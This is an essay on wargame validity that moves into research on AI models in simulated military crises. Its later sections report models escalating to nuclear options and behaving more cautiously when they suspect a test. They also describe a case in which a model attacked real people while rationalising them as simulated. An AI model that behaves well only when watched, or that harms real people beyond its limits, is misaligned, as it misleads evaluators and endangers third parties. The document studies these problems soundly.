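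Actions take a different amount of time in a game than in a real crisis. In *Professional Wargaming*, Curry (2020) describes watching soldiers train on Virtual Battlespace 3, a computer simulation that runs in real time. Because the players sat close together in one room, they gave orders faster than soldiers in the field. They also regrouped quickly after storming a building, whereas a real assault would have left them shaken and half deaf in a cloud of dust. A freighter game that compresses nine hours into an afternoon would also leave out exhaustion and the wait for a reply from headquarters.

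Adjudication in a wargame can be rigid or free. In a rigid game, rules and tables determine the result of every move. The Prussian army's early games were rigid, and their umpires needed thick rulebooks. Around 1870, the Prussian officer Verdy du Vernois introduced free games, in which umpires with recent combat experience used their own judgment. Free games are faster, but Rubel explains that their umpires sometimes decide what situation the sponsor needs next, then choose battle results that would produce it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan, but it can't show who would win.

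A lucky run of dice can distort the result of a rigid game. In one that Rubel describes, a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, but it rolled several hits in a row and wrecked a much larger Blue fleet. The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000, but a game with a hundred rolls has about a 1 in 40 chance of such a run somewhere. Analysts would see that the result was a freak if they repeated the game a thousand times, but most wargames are played only once.

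People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a sound wargame. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese fleet played through their plan. Their umpires restored a Japanese carrier that had been sunk by a roll of the dice, and historians often cite this as a sign of overconfidence. Rubel defends the umpires, because the hit came from high-flying bombers, which rarely hit ships. He is more troubled that when somebody asked during the game what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking Midway, the planners neither changed the plan nor ordered more searches of that area. In the real battle, American carriers did ambush the Japanese carriers and sank four of them.

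### Six meanings of "valid"

People who call a wargame valid may mean quite different things.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | How a freighter game could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | People who know the subject find the game realistic | Retired captains laugh at the frigate's orders |
| Content | The game includes what matters to the question | The rules ignore that a rival captain needs permission to fire |
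| Construct | A measurement captures what it is supposed to capture | Analysts count warning shots as willingness to go to war, but players fire them to liven up a dull move |
| Internal | The factor that designers changed caused the difference between games | Blue has a new radar in half of the games, but those games also have the better players |
| External | The result holds outside the game | Players open fire because nobody can die |
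| Predictive | Forecasts from such games match later events | Captains back down in most games but not at sea |

Face validity is the easiest kind to obtain and the most dangerous to rely on, because an expensive game with real admirals and good maps will look right to almost everybody, including its sponsors. External validity matters most to a government with one decision to make, but it is the hardest to check because it can be tested directly only against the crisis itself.

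In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), a working group of experienced professional wargamers, proposed a practical test of validity with four conditions. The sponsor's objectives must suit a game and shape its design, the players must follow that design, the report must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. The group calls these conditions necessary but insufficient. They are insufficient because a game could meet all four even if its Red side behaved nothing like the real rival. The fourth condition also has little to do with truth, since a sponsor may accept a game because it flatters the sponsor's plan.

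Their advice on preventing abuse is more useful. Blue must be able to lose. The sponsor may play Red, but should not play Blue or adjudicate. An independent board should examine the assumptions, the data and the adjudication. The same rules would suit a game that tests an AI's advice. The agency that bought the AI should not decide what happens when Blue follows that advice.

### What hindsight did to old games

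Curry compared declassified and commercial wargames with each other and with later wars. Several Cold War rule sets cover a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain tank 750 metres away. The chance of destroying the Chieftain is 96% in a British set, 69% and 50% in two others, and 6% in an American one. Players who learned tactics from the British set would have learned the opposite of what players learned from the American one.

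The British figure is for a single shot, while the others are for turns of 30 or 40 seconds. This difference could explain part of the spread, but it makes the 6% harder to explain, because a turn leaves time for at least one shot. The rule sets that give 50% and 6% both use 30-second turns, and the 50% set was developed from the 6% set.

Better data might not have fixed this. Curry cites a historical analysis concluding that soldiers shoot about ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, and about ten times worse in exercises than on a firing range. A designer who used hit rates from the range could overestimate accuracy in battle by a factor of a hundred.

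Wargames have left out both lessons their designers should have known and facts they could not have known. British army rules of 1896 advised that a frontal cavalry attack on guns "will entail heavy loss, but should not be considered impracticable", four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade. The US Naval War College's rules of 1936 did not include the Japanese Long Lance torpedo, because American intelligence had not discovered its range. These rules also gave aircraft a minor role and expected battleships to decide the war in one great daytime battle. Air power dominated the Pacific War, which involved many smaller battles, often at night.

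Yet Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in that war, said in 1950 that the college's games had anticipated everything except the kamikaze attacks. Both accounts can be partly right, because the games misjudged how ships would fight but correctly predicted that the fleet would need island bases on the way to the Philippines. According to Rubel, games in the 1920s and 1930s kept showing this need, but officers who wanted to sail there directly resisted the conclusion for years. Curry himself warns against judging the games by their rules alone, since rules have to cover battles that nobody expects.

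Curry's largest claim is his calculation that until the mid-1970s, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had fought back. A Soviet tank division on the attack needed about 1,000 tons of supplies a day, but he reports that it had only 250 supply vehicles before 1973, compared with 1,500 by 1980. He found no sign of this weakness in the Western wargames he could examine. The claim shows how a simple game can expose a gap in elaborate ones, but it needs more support from archives because Curry noticed the problem while playing a hobby wargame and most of the relevant games are still secret or lost.

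A 2003 board game about a war in Ukraine assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately send as many. Writing in 2020, after six years of smaller-scale fighting in the Donbas region, Curry called these assumptions about scale completely wrong. Two years later Russia invaded with a force that Western governments put at 150,000 or more, though NATO still sent no troops. A scenario can be good even if it hasn't happened yet, but one later event is a weak test of a game, as it is of a forecast.

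Curry picked examples of error, so they can't show how common errors are. He still considers games valuable for training and for understanding an opponent's point of view. One of the successes he cites benefited from repeated feedback from real attacks, which a one-time decision lacks. During the Second World War, Captain Gilbert Roberts and his staff in Britain used games to reconstruct submarine attacks on convoys, devised new tactics and taught them to escort commanders. The commanders then tried the tactics at sea against submarines that attacked week after week, and the staff used their reports to correct the next games.

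### The case for running hundreds of games

Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". At best, a game points to possibilities in a conflict and to some likely links between cause and effect. He says it can't predict because war depends on thousands of accidents that no single commander controls, and because designers have to leave out most of reality, sometimes without knowing which parts matter.

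Other researchers think wargamers have given up too early. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues set out a programme in *Next-generation wargames* (2018), and *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) explains the reasoning. A single game shows one possible future, and nobody can tell whether it is typical. If one side has a new weapon and the game ends in nuclear war, nobody knows how it would have ended without the weapon. Umpires make this worse, because they can steer the game towards what a sponsor wants. The remedy is an ordinary experiment in which researchers run the same game with many groups, give the weapon to a random half of them, and compare the outcomes.

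*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL, an online game for three players, to study a long-running dispute about smaller nuclear weapons. Some strategists think these weapons prevent war by making threats more believable, while others think they make nuclear use more tempting. Each player runs an imaginary country on a map of hexagons and scores points over five rounds for building, gathering resources and keeping territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. The software applies the rules, so the game needs no umpire.

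In 209 games, the nuclear countries had only large weapons, each of which destroyed six hexagons. In 216 games, they also had a small weapon that destroyed one hexagon and another that disabled one hexagon's infrastructure. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed people about what they would do in similar situations. Respondents were more likely to escalate when they had the extra weapons, and this tendency was weaker in the game. In both settings, people used smaller weapons in place of larger ones.

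These are large numbers for a wargame, but they still leave much uncertainty. If about half of all games involved nuclear use, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 percentage points. It would probably miss a five-point increase in the risk of nuclear war caused by a new weapon, even though an increase of that size would matter enormously.

The harder objection concerns realism. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), who helped to develop SIGNAL, argue in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* that players need not behave as they would in real life, because the purpose is to compare two versions of the same game. That is correct for internal validity, but a government that wants to use the result has to assume that the difference between the versions would be similar in reality, and it may not be. For example,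 small nuclear weapons are expected to be tempting partly because they kill fewer civilians, which weakens the moral barrier to using them. In SIGNAL that barrier barely exists to begin with, because the weapons only destroy hexagons, so the game may not be able to show what happens when the barrier weakens.

Fixed rules also limit what players can invent. If a Blue player offers to let a neutral country inspect the freighter, a human umpire can deal with the offer even if the designers never thought of it, but software can do so only if somebody has programmed inspections. SIGNAL allows more freedom than this may suggest, because its players can talk. They have negotiated promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and have made and broken alliances. But Goldblum and Reddie acknowledge the tension between experimental control and a realistic world in which players can make meaningful choices.

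The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rubel accepts that repeated, simple games can yield proper statistical data on how military staffs pass orders and reports, because the players really are passing orders and reports. I think any wargame result should be judged by whether the thing being measured actually happens in the room.

In a freighter game, players really do misread messages and argue about ambiguous orders, so repeated games could show how often that happens and whether clearer wording reduces it. But no player is really afraid of dying or losing office. An article in War on the Rocks reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames it reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance or include enough control games.

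### Students, game theorists and eight real conflicts

Testing the predictive validity of wargames requires games about conflicts whose outcomes are known. Green (2002) ran such a test in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* and Green (2005) extended it in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The games were simple role-plays with no umpire. Each student received a description of one role and then read about the conflict. The students negotiated in groups, usually for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. They then matched their decision to one on a short list. Other students and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, read about the same conflicts and picked the most likely decision from the same list without role-playing.

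Green also asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how often they expected each method to be right. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-plays and 30% for students using their own judgment. The table shows the share of forecasts that were right.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
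| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

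The role-plays beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 times. When Green used the most common decision among the role-plays of each conflict as the forecast, it was right in seven cases out of eight. Role-playing probably did better because the players saw how each side reacted to the other, while a person who only reads about a dispute has to imagine those reactions.

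The averages come from 105 role-plays of only eight conflicts. Ten groups that act out the same dispute share its description and its list of options, so they are not ten independent tests of the method. Seven successes in eight independent conflicts would be compatible with a true success rate from 47% to nearly 100%.

The short list also makes prediction much easier. Each list included a decision that Green counted as correct, and researchers compiled six of the eight lists after the conflicts were over. A government in the middle of a crisis has to write its own list, which may omit what eventually happens. Even on the study's lists, no option fully matched the real decision in three of the eight conflicts, according to most of the five people who compared them.

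Participants might have recognised the real conflicts, though this is a smaller worry. Green disguised them and excluded forecasts from people who correctly identified them, and nobody recognised the three he added in 2005. A half-remembered news story could still have influenced someone who never connected it with the exercise.

The evidence that role-plays predict better than game theorists is weaker than the evidence that role-plays predict well. The game theorists were unpaid volunteers who spent well under an hour on each conflict and apparently built no formal models. The comparison also depends on which conflicts are included. Green's first study included a drug company's decision about whether to keep selling a harmful product, on which game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-plays 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued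 for leaving it out because the consumers on the other side took no part in the role-play. Without it, the game theorists' average in that study fell from 37% to 28%. Armstrong's reason is sensible, but he was not a neutral reviewer, since four of the six original conflicts came from his own research.

Only the dispute between Iraq and Syria resembles the freighter crisis. Both countries had massed troops on their border. Nine of the ten role-plays correctly ended with Syria releasing more water, which is impressive, but anyone who always predicts that a crisis will end without war would also have been right.

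### Whether it matters who plays

Green's students did well in roles far from their own lives, which is surprising if games need expert players. PolicyEd lists players with the right expertise and demographics among the requirements for a good analytic game. Green's evidence on whether players need to suit their roles is thin. In the steel company case, he matched students to roles in eight groups, giving the role of chairman to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to students with quantitative skills. Five of those eight groups got the right answer, as did five of the nine groups without such matching.

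He also recruited experienced negotiators, managers and mediators for two role-plays of the nurses' dispute. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, while most student groups finished within an hour. When Green asked the professionals how the talks would have ended, both groups named the correct outcome. Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but plausibly the professionals bargained harder and the students settled because they wanted to go home. A similar difference between players in a crisis game could affect whether the frigate fires.

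Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the question as empirical. They cite studies in which experts and non-experts both showed biases, though not necessarily the same ones. A government could run the freighter game with fifty groups of naval officers and fifty groups of students, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points in how often the frigate fires. If officers and students behaved alike, students could stand in for officers in later games. But the government still wouldn't know whether either group behaves like the rival's captain, who grew up in another country and answers to another government.

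### Using a game to question a forecast

Suppose the government plays the freighter game ten times and nobody opens fire. By the zero-failure rule, the chance of shooting in another such game could still be as high as 26%. The ten games are therefore consistent with the AI's estimate of 10%, but also with 1% or 20%. More games without shooting would lower the upper limit only for games with similar players and rules, and they wouldn't show how much those players differ from the people on the frigate.

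A single game that does end in shooting can be more useful. Suppose Blue jams the frigate's radio before sending a helicopter to the freighter. The Red captain can't reach headquarters, assumes the helicopter is attacking and shoots it down. Analysts can check each step without knowing how likely the whole sequence is. Technicians can say whether the jamming would cut the frigate's link to headquarters, and intelligence officers may know the captain's standing orders for when the link fails. If the steps are plausible, the government can ask whether the AI accounted for the jamming in its 10% estimate.

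Role-plays have produced similar warnings before. Armstrong reports that when a forecasting institute was negotiating royalties with its publisher, people using their own judgment saw a 12% chance that the talks would end in cancellation of the contract. In role-plays, 42% ended that way. The most common forecast was still an agreement, but the real talks ended in cancellation. One case can't show that 42% was the right figure, but it was high enough to justify preparing for a breakdown.

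However, a wargame's results only help if people are willing to take them seriously. Managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once acted out how rival generators would behave in a newly competitive market. The managers ignored the results because they contradicted their beliefs so strongly. One manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost".

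The players' reasons are often more useful than their final move. If three Red captains fire because they have lost contact with headquarters, the government can avoid disrupting their communications without knowing whether the original danger was 5% or 20%. The choice is harder if games reveal one route to war after intercepting the missiles and another after letting them through. The government then has to judge which route is more likely, and the games are little help with that.

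## Testing AI systems in simulated crises

If AI systems played every role, a government could run the freighter wargame a thousand times in a weekend, changing one detail at a time. What it could learn depends on how it plans to use the AI.

An organisation might test an AI in a simulated crisis to find out whether it can stand in for a rival captain, whether its own decisions are any good, or what it will recommend in a real crisis. People often confuse these questions. A stand-in should make the choices the real captain would make, including the bad ones, so a brilliant strategist would be a poor stand-in for a reckless captain. An AI that is cautious in a simulation may be cautious only because it detects the simulation, in which case it may act differently in a real crisis.

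### Do models choose what people would choose?

Rivera and colleagues (2024) produced some of the best-known early results. They put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of countries in simulations that involved cyberattacks and invasions. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early in the game. Peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The study had no human comparison, so it couldn't show whether people in the same position would also have escalated.

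*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with AI models in a simulated crisis. The study recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a crisis near Taiwan, in which small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. In the first move, the team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, it planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, with one model simulating all the members of a team. Each set-up ran 80 times.

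The game offered 21 possible actions. For 16 of them, the difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose the action was not statistically significant, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this measure, the weakest model was the most similar to humans, but the standard is loose with so few teams. If half the human teams choose an action, a comparison of 48 teams with 80 simulated games has about a 40% chance of missing a true difference of 20 percentage points.

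Personality and disagreement also played less of a role in the simulated teams than they do in real ones. When Lamparth and colleagues told a model that all the players were pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, its choices did not change significantly. The simulated discussions had little real disagreement and kept up what the researchers call "a farcical harmony".

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on exercises that universities had already run for teaching. Groups of students had played countries or organisations in four crises, including a confrontation over Greenland and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefings and menus of economic, security and political actions.

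| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 | Same choice as students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so random choice would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students' actions little or no more often than chance. But both the models and the students moved towards harsher actions between the rounds, so an analyst who compared only average severity would miss that their individual choices had mostly stopped matching.

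The low agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of students would agree with each other. The study covers 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, roughly one per role and menu, so it probably has no second group of students to compare with the first. The players were students, so a model that failed to imitate them might still imitate diplomats.

### The same average for different reasons

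In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) examined this gap between group results and individual choices with far more players. They repeated a large human experiment based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate earn 7 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two defectors also earn nothing. In one version, each of 625 players on a grid played repeated rounds against four neighbours.

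The researchers tried nine openly available models and continued with Llama 4 because its overall level of cooperation was closest to that of humans. This selection guaranteed some resemblance in the average. People on the grid cooperated 37% of the time on average, and the AI players 29%. In both the human and the simulated groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off.

Individual people varied much more than the AI players in how often they cooperated. Some cooperated often and others hardly ever, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players, compared with 7 for the AI players. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the spreads were close (16 points for people and 15 for the AI players), but the average cooperation rates were nine points apart. The AI players also responded differently from people to what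 their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the AI players with players who chose at random made some of the group's fluctuations more realistic, but did not correct how the remaining AI players responded to their neighbours.

A government that uses AI captains to estimate a risk could be badly misled by this kind of agreement. Here is an invented set of results from 100 freighter games with human captains and 100 with AI captains:

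| Condition | Human captain fires | AI captain fires |
|---|---|---|
| Radio working (80 games) | 0 | 8 |
| Radio jammed (20 games) | 10 | 2 |
| All 100 games | 10 | 10 |

The estimated overall risk is 10% in both sets of games. But human captains fire only when they lose contact with headquarters, while AI captains fire equally often whether or not the radio works. If the government plans to jam the frigate's radio, the estimated risk is 50% based on the human games but still 10% based on the AI games. The matching overall figures in the bottom row don't apply to this plan, because jamming makes captains lose contact more often.

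Another way to judge how closely an AI resembles the adversary it plays is to ask people who know the real one. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how George Mason University's National Security Institute did this in a November 2025 game. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, a model several generations behind the current ones. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, protested at the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil and staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression. The attachés recognised Russia's style in these moves and disagreed over how to respond.

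Experts on Russia who reviewed the game thought the AI was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move, and it did not put avoiding humiliation above everything else. Wolfe attributes part of this to the instructions, which penalised escalation and included almost nothing about the personality of Russia's leader. The experts' reaction is evidence of face validity, from a single game of five turns. Their criticism matters more than their praise for the freighter crisis, because the government mostly fears a captain who panics or feels insulted, and an AI captain this rational would rarely do either.

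*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the moves of eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland with the behaviour of states in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is more direct than relying on students or expert reviewers, who don't show what states actually do. A close match would be better evidence than an expert's impression, although the models' training data probably covers many of those disputes.

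### Winning a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) made models play against each other, so the games had winners. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw these actions described only in words, without the numbers Payne used to rank them. Both sides moved at the same time, and a simulated accident occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

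In three of the games, a model played against a copy of itself. The other 18 produced these results:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

An evaluator who had seen only the games without a deadline would have ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 last, but the two swapped places in games with a deadline. The number of games is small, however. If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's would still occur about 6% of the time, as would one as uneven as Claude's. The two reversals also partly reflect the same games, because Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

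GPT-5.2's conduct changed along with its results, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a typical game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, which also differed in what was at stake. Isolating the effect of a deadline would require running the same scenario with and without one.

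The models made the same mistake about each other that a human evaluator might make. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini noted that its opponent tended not to follow through on threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini had 18 observations of its opponent, but none came from a final turn on which GPT-5.2 was about to lose.

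Winning these games is also a questionable measure of good judgment. Claude had the best overall record, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing badly. Most heads of government would prefer an adviser that lost some territory and avoided nuclear war. The scoring did not count deaths, and the ranking might have been different if it had.

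The design of a game may also account for much of the aggression that researchers observe. At least one side made nuclear signals in every one of Payne's games, which offered models many nuclear actions and a chance of outright victory. The AI in Wolfe's NATO game, which had a penalty for escalation, never threatened nuclear war. The models differed too, so this is not a controlled test, but it is a reason not to describe "AI" as warlike or cautious based on one game.

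### Asking the same question twice

Researchers have no set of correct answers for a nuclear crisis, so they often run an easier test that checks whether a model gives the same advice when the situation has not changed. Consistency is not enough for good judgment, but if a model gives contradictory recommendations on the same facts, they cannot all be the best choice.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for written advice in a version of the Taiwan game (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024). They collected 20 answers at a time and compared every pair, using a score that runs from about 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gives an average score of 0.08, reordering a text gives 0.17 and changing its meaning gives 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as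 a real difference in content. All five models exceeded that level, and no pair of answers gave the same advice.

Some of this variation comes from randomness in how models choose words. Shrivastava and colleagues also removed that randomness and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than random sampling had. A ministry therefore can't make its AI adviser reliable just by removing the randomness, because the advice might still depend on how an official words the question.

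*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving about 380,000 answers.

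On the questions about escalation, a model's five answers all agreed only 43% of the time. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its five answers and something non-nuclear in the others. Less than 2% of each model's answers recommended a nuclear strike, so most of the nuclear recommendations were threats.

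A government that asks once would not notice this. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time when given a particular set of facts. Four times out of five, the government gets a milder recommendation and no sign that the model could have recommended the threat. Even if it asks five times, there is a 33% chance that the threat never appears (0.8 to the fifth power). Asking twenty times would reduce that chance to about 1% and cost almost nothing.

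Repeating a test shows how consistent a model's advice is, but not whether the advice is sound. Of the eight models, Google's was the most consistent on escalation and recommended "no escalation" most often. But it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Changing a single detail could also change the advice considerably here. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers included a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the best advice may differ between them. A result from the earlier Taiwan game is harder to defend. Lamparth and colleagues found that when they told GPT-3.5 that the president wanted to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation,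 it fired at Chinese boats more often than when they gave it no such priorities.

Most of these studies are limited because they make models choose from a fixed list of options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Most of the models' alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a military fallback. A real adviser could suggest the same alternatives, and the conditions could matter more than the option.

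### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this awareness could distort a crisis game in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. A similar problem arises with human players, but a government knows that its officers can tell a game from a war, whereas it has to find out whether an AI can.

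Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions the possibility of a test in its written reasoning, or by asking it afterwards what it thought the exercise was for. The two measures can disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, showing that Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time when asked, and its successor Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so anyone who relied on them alone would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

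Neither measure shows whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. To find out, researchers have to alter that awareness, for instance by inserting or deleting remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, or by changing its internal activity. Such changes have affected behaviour in several experiments, though not always in the same direction.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the test results can understate how often it would give reckless advice in a real crisis. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and gives reckless advice in 20% of the others. The evaluator would see reckless advice in 2% of all tests, but the rate in real crises would be 20% if the model never suspected a test. The evaluator could correct for this by looking only at the tests that the model did not recognise. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the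 tests it does not recognise may be unusual in other ways.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the organisation considered its own results unreliable.

In a war experiment with more recent models, adding one sentence to the prompt changed their answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each scenario described five facts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, as either "low" or "high". Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

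The average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's score fell, by amounts ranging from 5 points for one Google model to 27 for another, which then scored almost zero whatever the facts were. The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The probability of success had the largest influence for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence for 12 when it was included. This shift happened mostly because models gave less weight to success and public support, rather than more weight to civilian lives.

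The distortion is hard to correct because the sentence also changes which facts affect the model's advice. A model that looks cautious in a test might give quite different advice in a crisis where victory seems likely. Adding 13 points to every score would fix the distortion only if awareness lowered every score by that amount.

Chupilkin's 13 points do not isolate the effect of evaluation awareness, because the sentence mentions human values as well as a test, and a model could treat it as an instruction to be humane. A version that said "Apply human values" without mentioning testing would help separate the two effects. The sentence is also far more explicit than the hints in most tests, and Chupilkin's scenarios contain much less detail than a real briefing would.

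### Replaying something that really happened

None of the crisis games compares a model's moves with its advice in a real version of the same crisis. The closest comparison comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had no part in the test, while describing them in its reasoning as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* to find out whether that mistaken belief explained its actions.

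The researchers took the model's own summary of its work from just before it acted and added up to 16 pieces of information. These indicated, with increasing clarity, that the target was a real and unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns while another system simulated the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the task and asked the model about the target.

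With about four additions, the model usually answered the direct question by saying that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But the additions did not lower its attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large reduction, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

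Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. A ministry might test an AI adviser by asking it questions, then later let it carry out part of a plan. These results suggest that good answers would be weak evidence about what it would do when carrying out the plan.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found evidence that weakens the usual excuse for bad behaviour in a simulation, which is that the model knew it wasn't real. Mythos 5 gave many poor reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For instance, it took signs that a person used AI tools as evidence that the person was an AI. Every invalid reason the researchers counted supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They therefore recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning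 mentions a simulation.

The replay is fairly encouraging for the value of simulations in general, because conduct that had occurred in the real world occurred again in a simulated one. It does not show that a simulation would have predicted the event beforehand, since the replay started from a record of the real case just before the critical step. The researchers also created 100 new, similar scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the harmful final step in 60% of those runs, so an evaluator who had used these scenarios before July would have had a clear warning.

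A low rate in the same scenarios is harder to interpret. Later Anthropic models did far better, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, and the researchers left the model out of the replay because they could not draw conclusions from its behaviour there.

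### What thousands of cheap games are good for

AI players are attractive because they remove a limit on how often exercises can be run. Solopova and colleagues point out that good exercises need expert organisers and trained participants, which limits how often anyone can run them. Wolfe makes a similar point about human teams that play the adversary.

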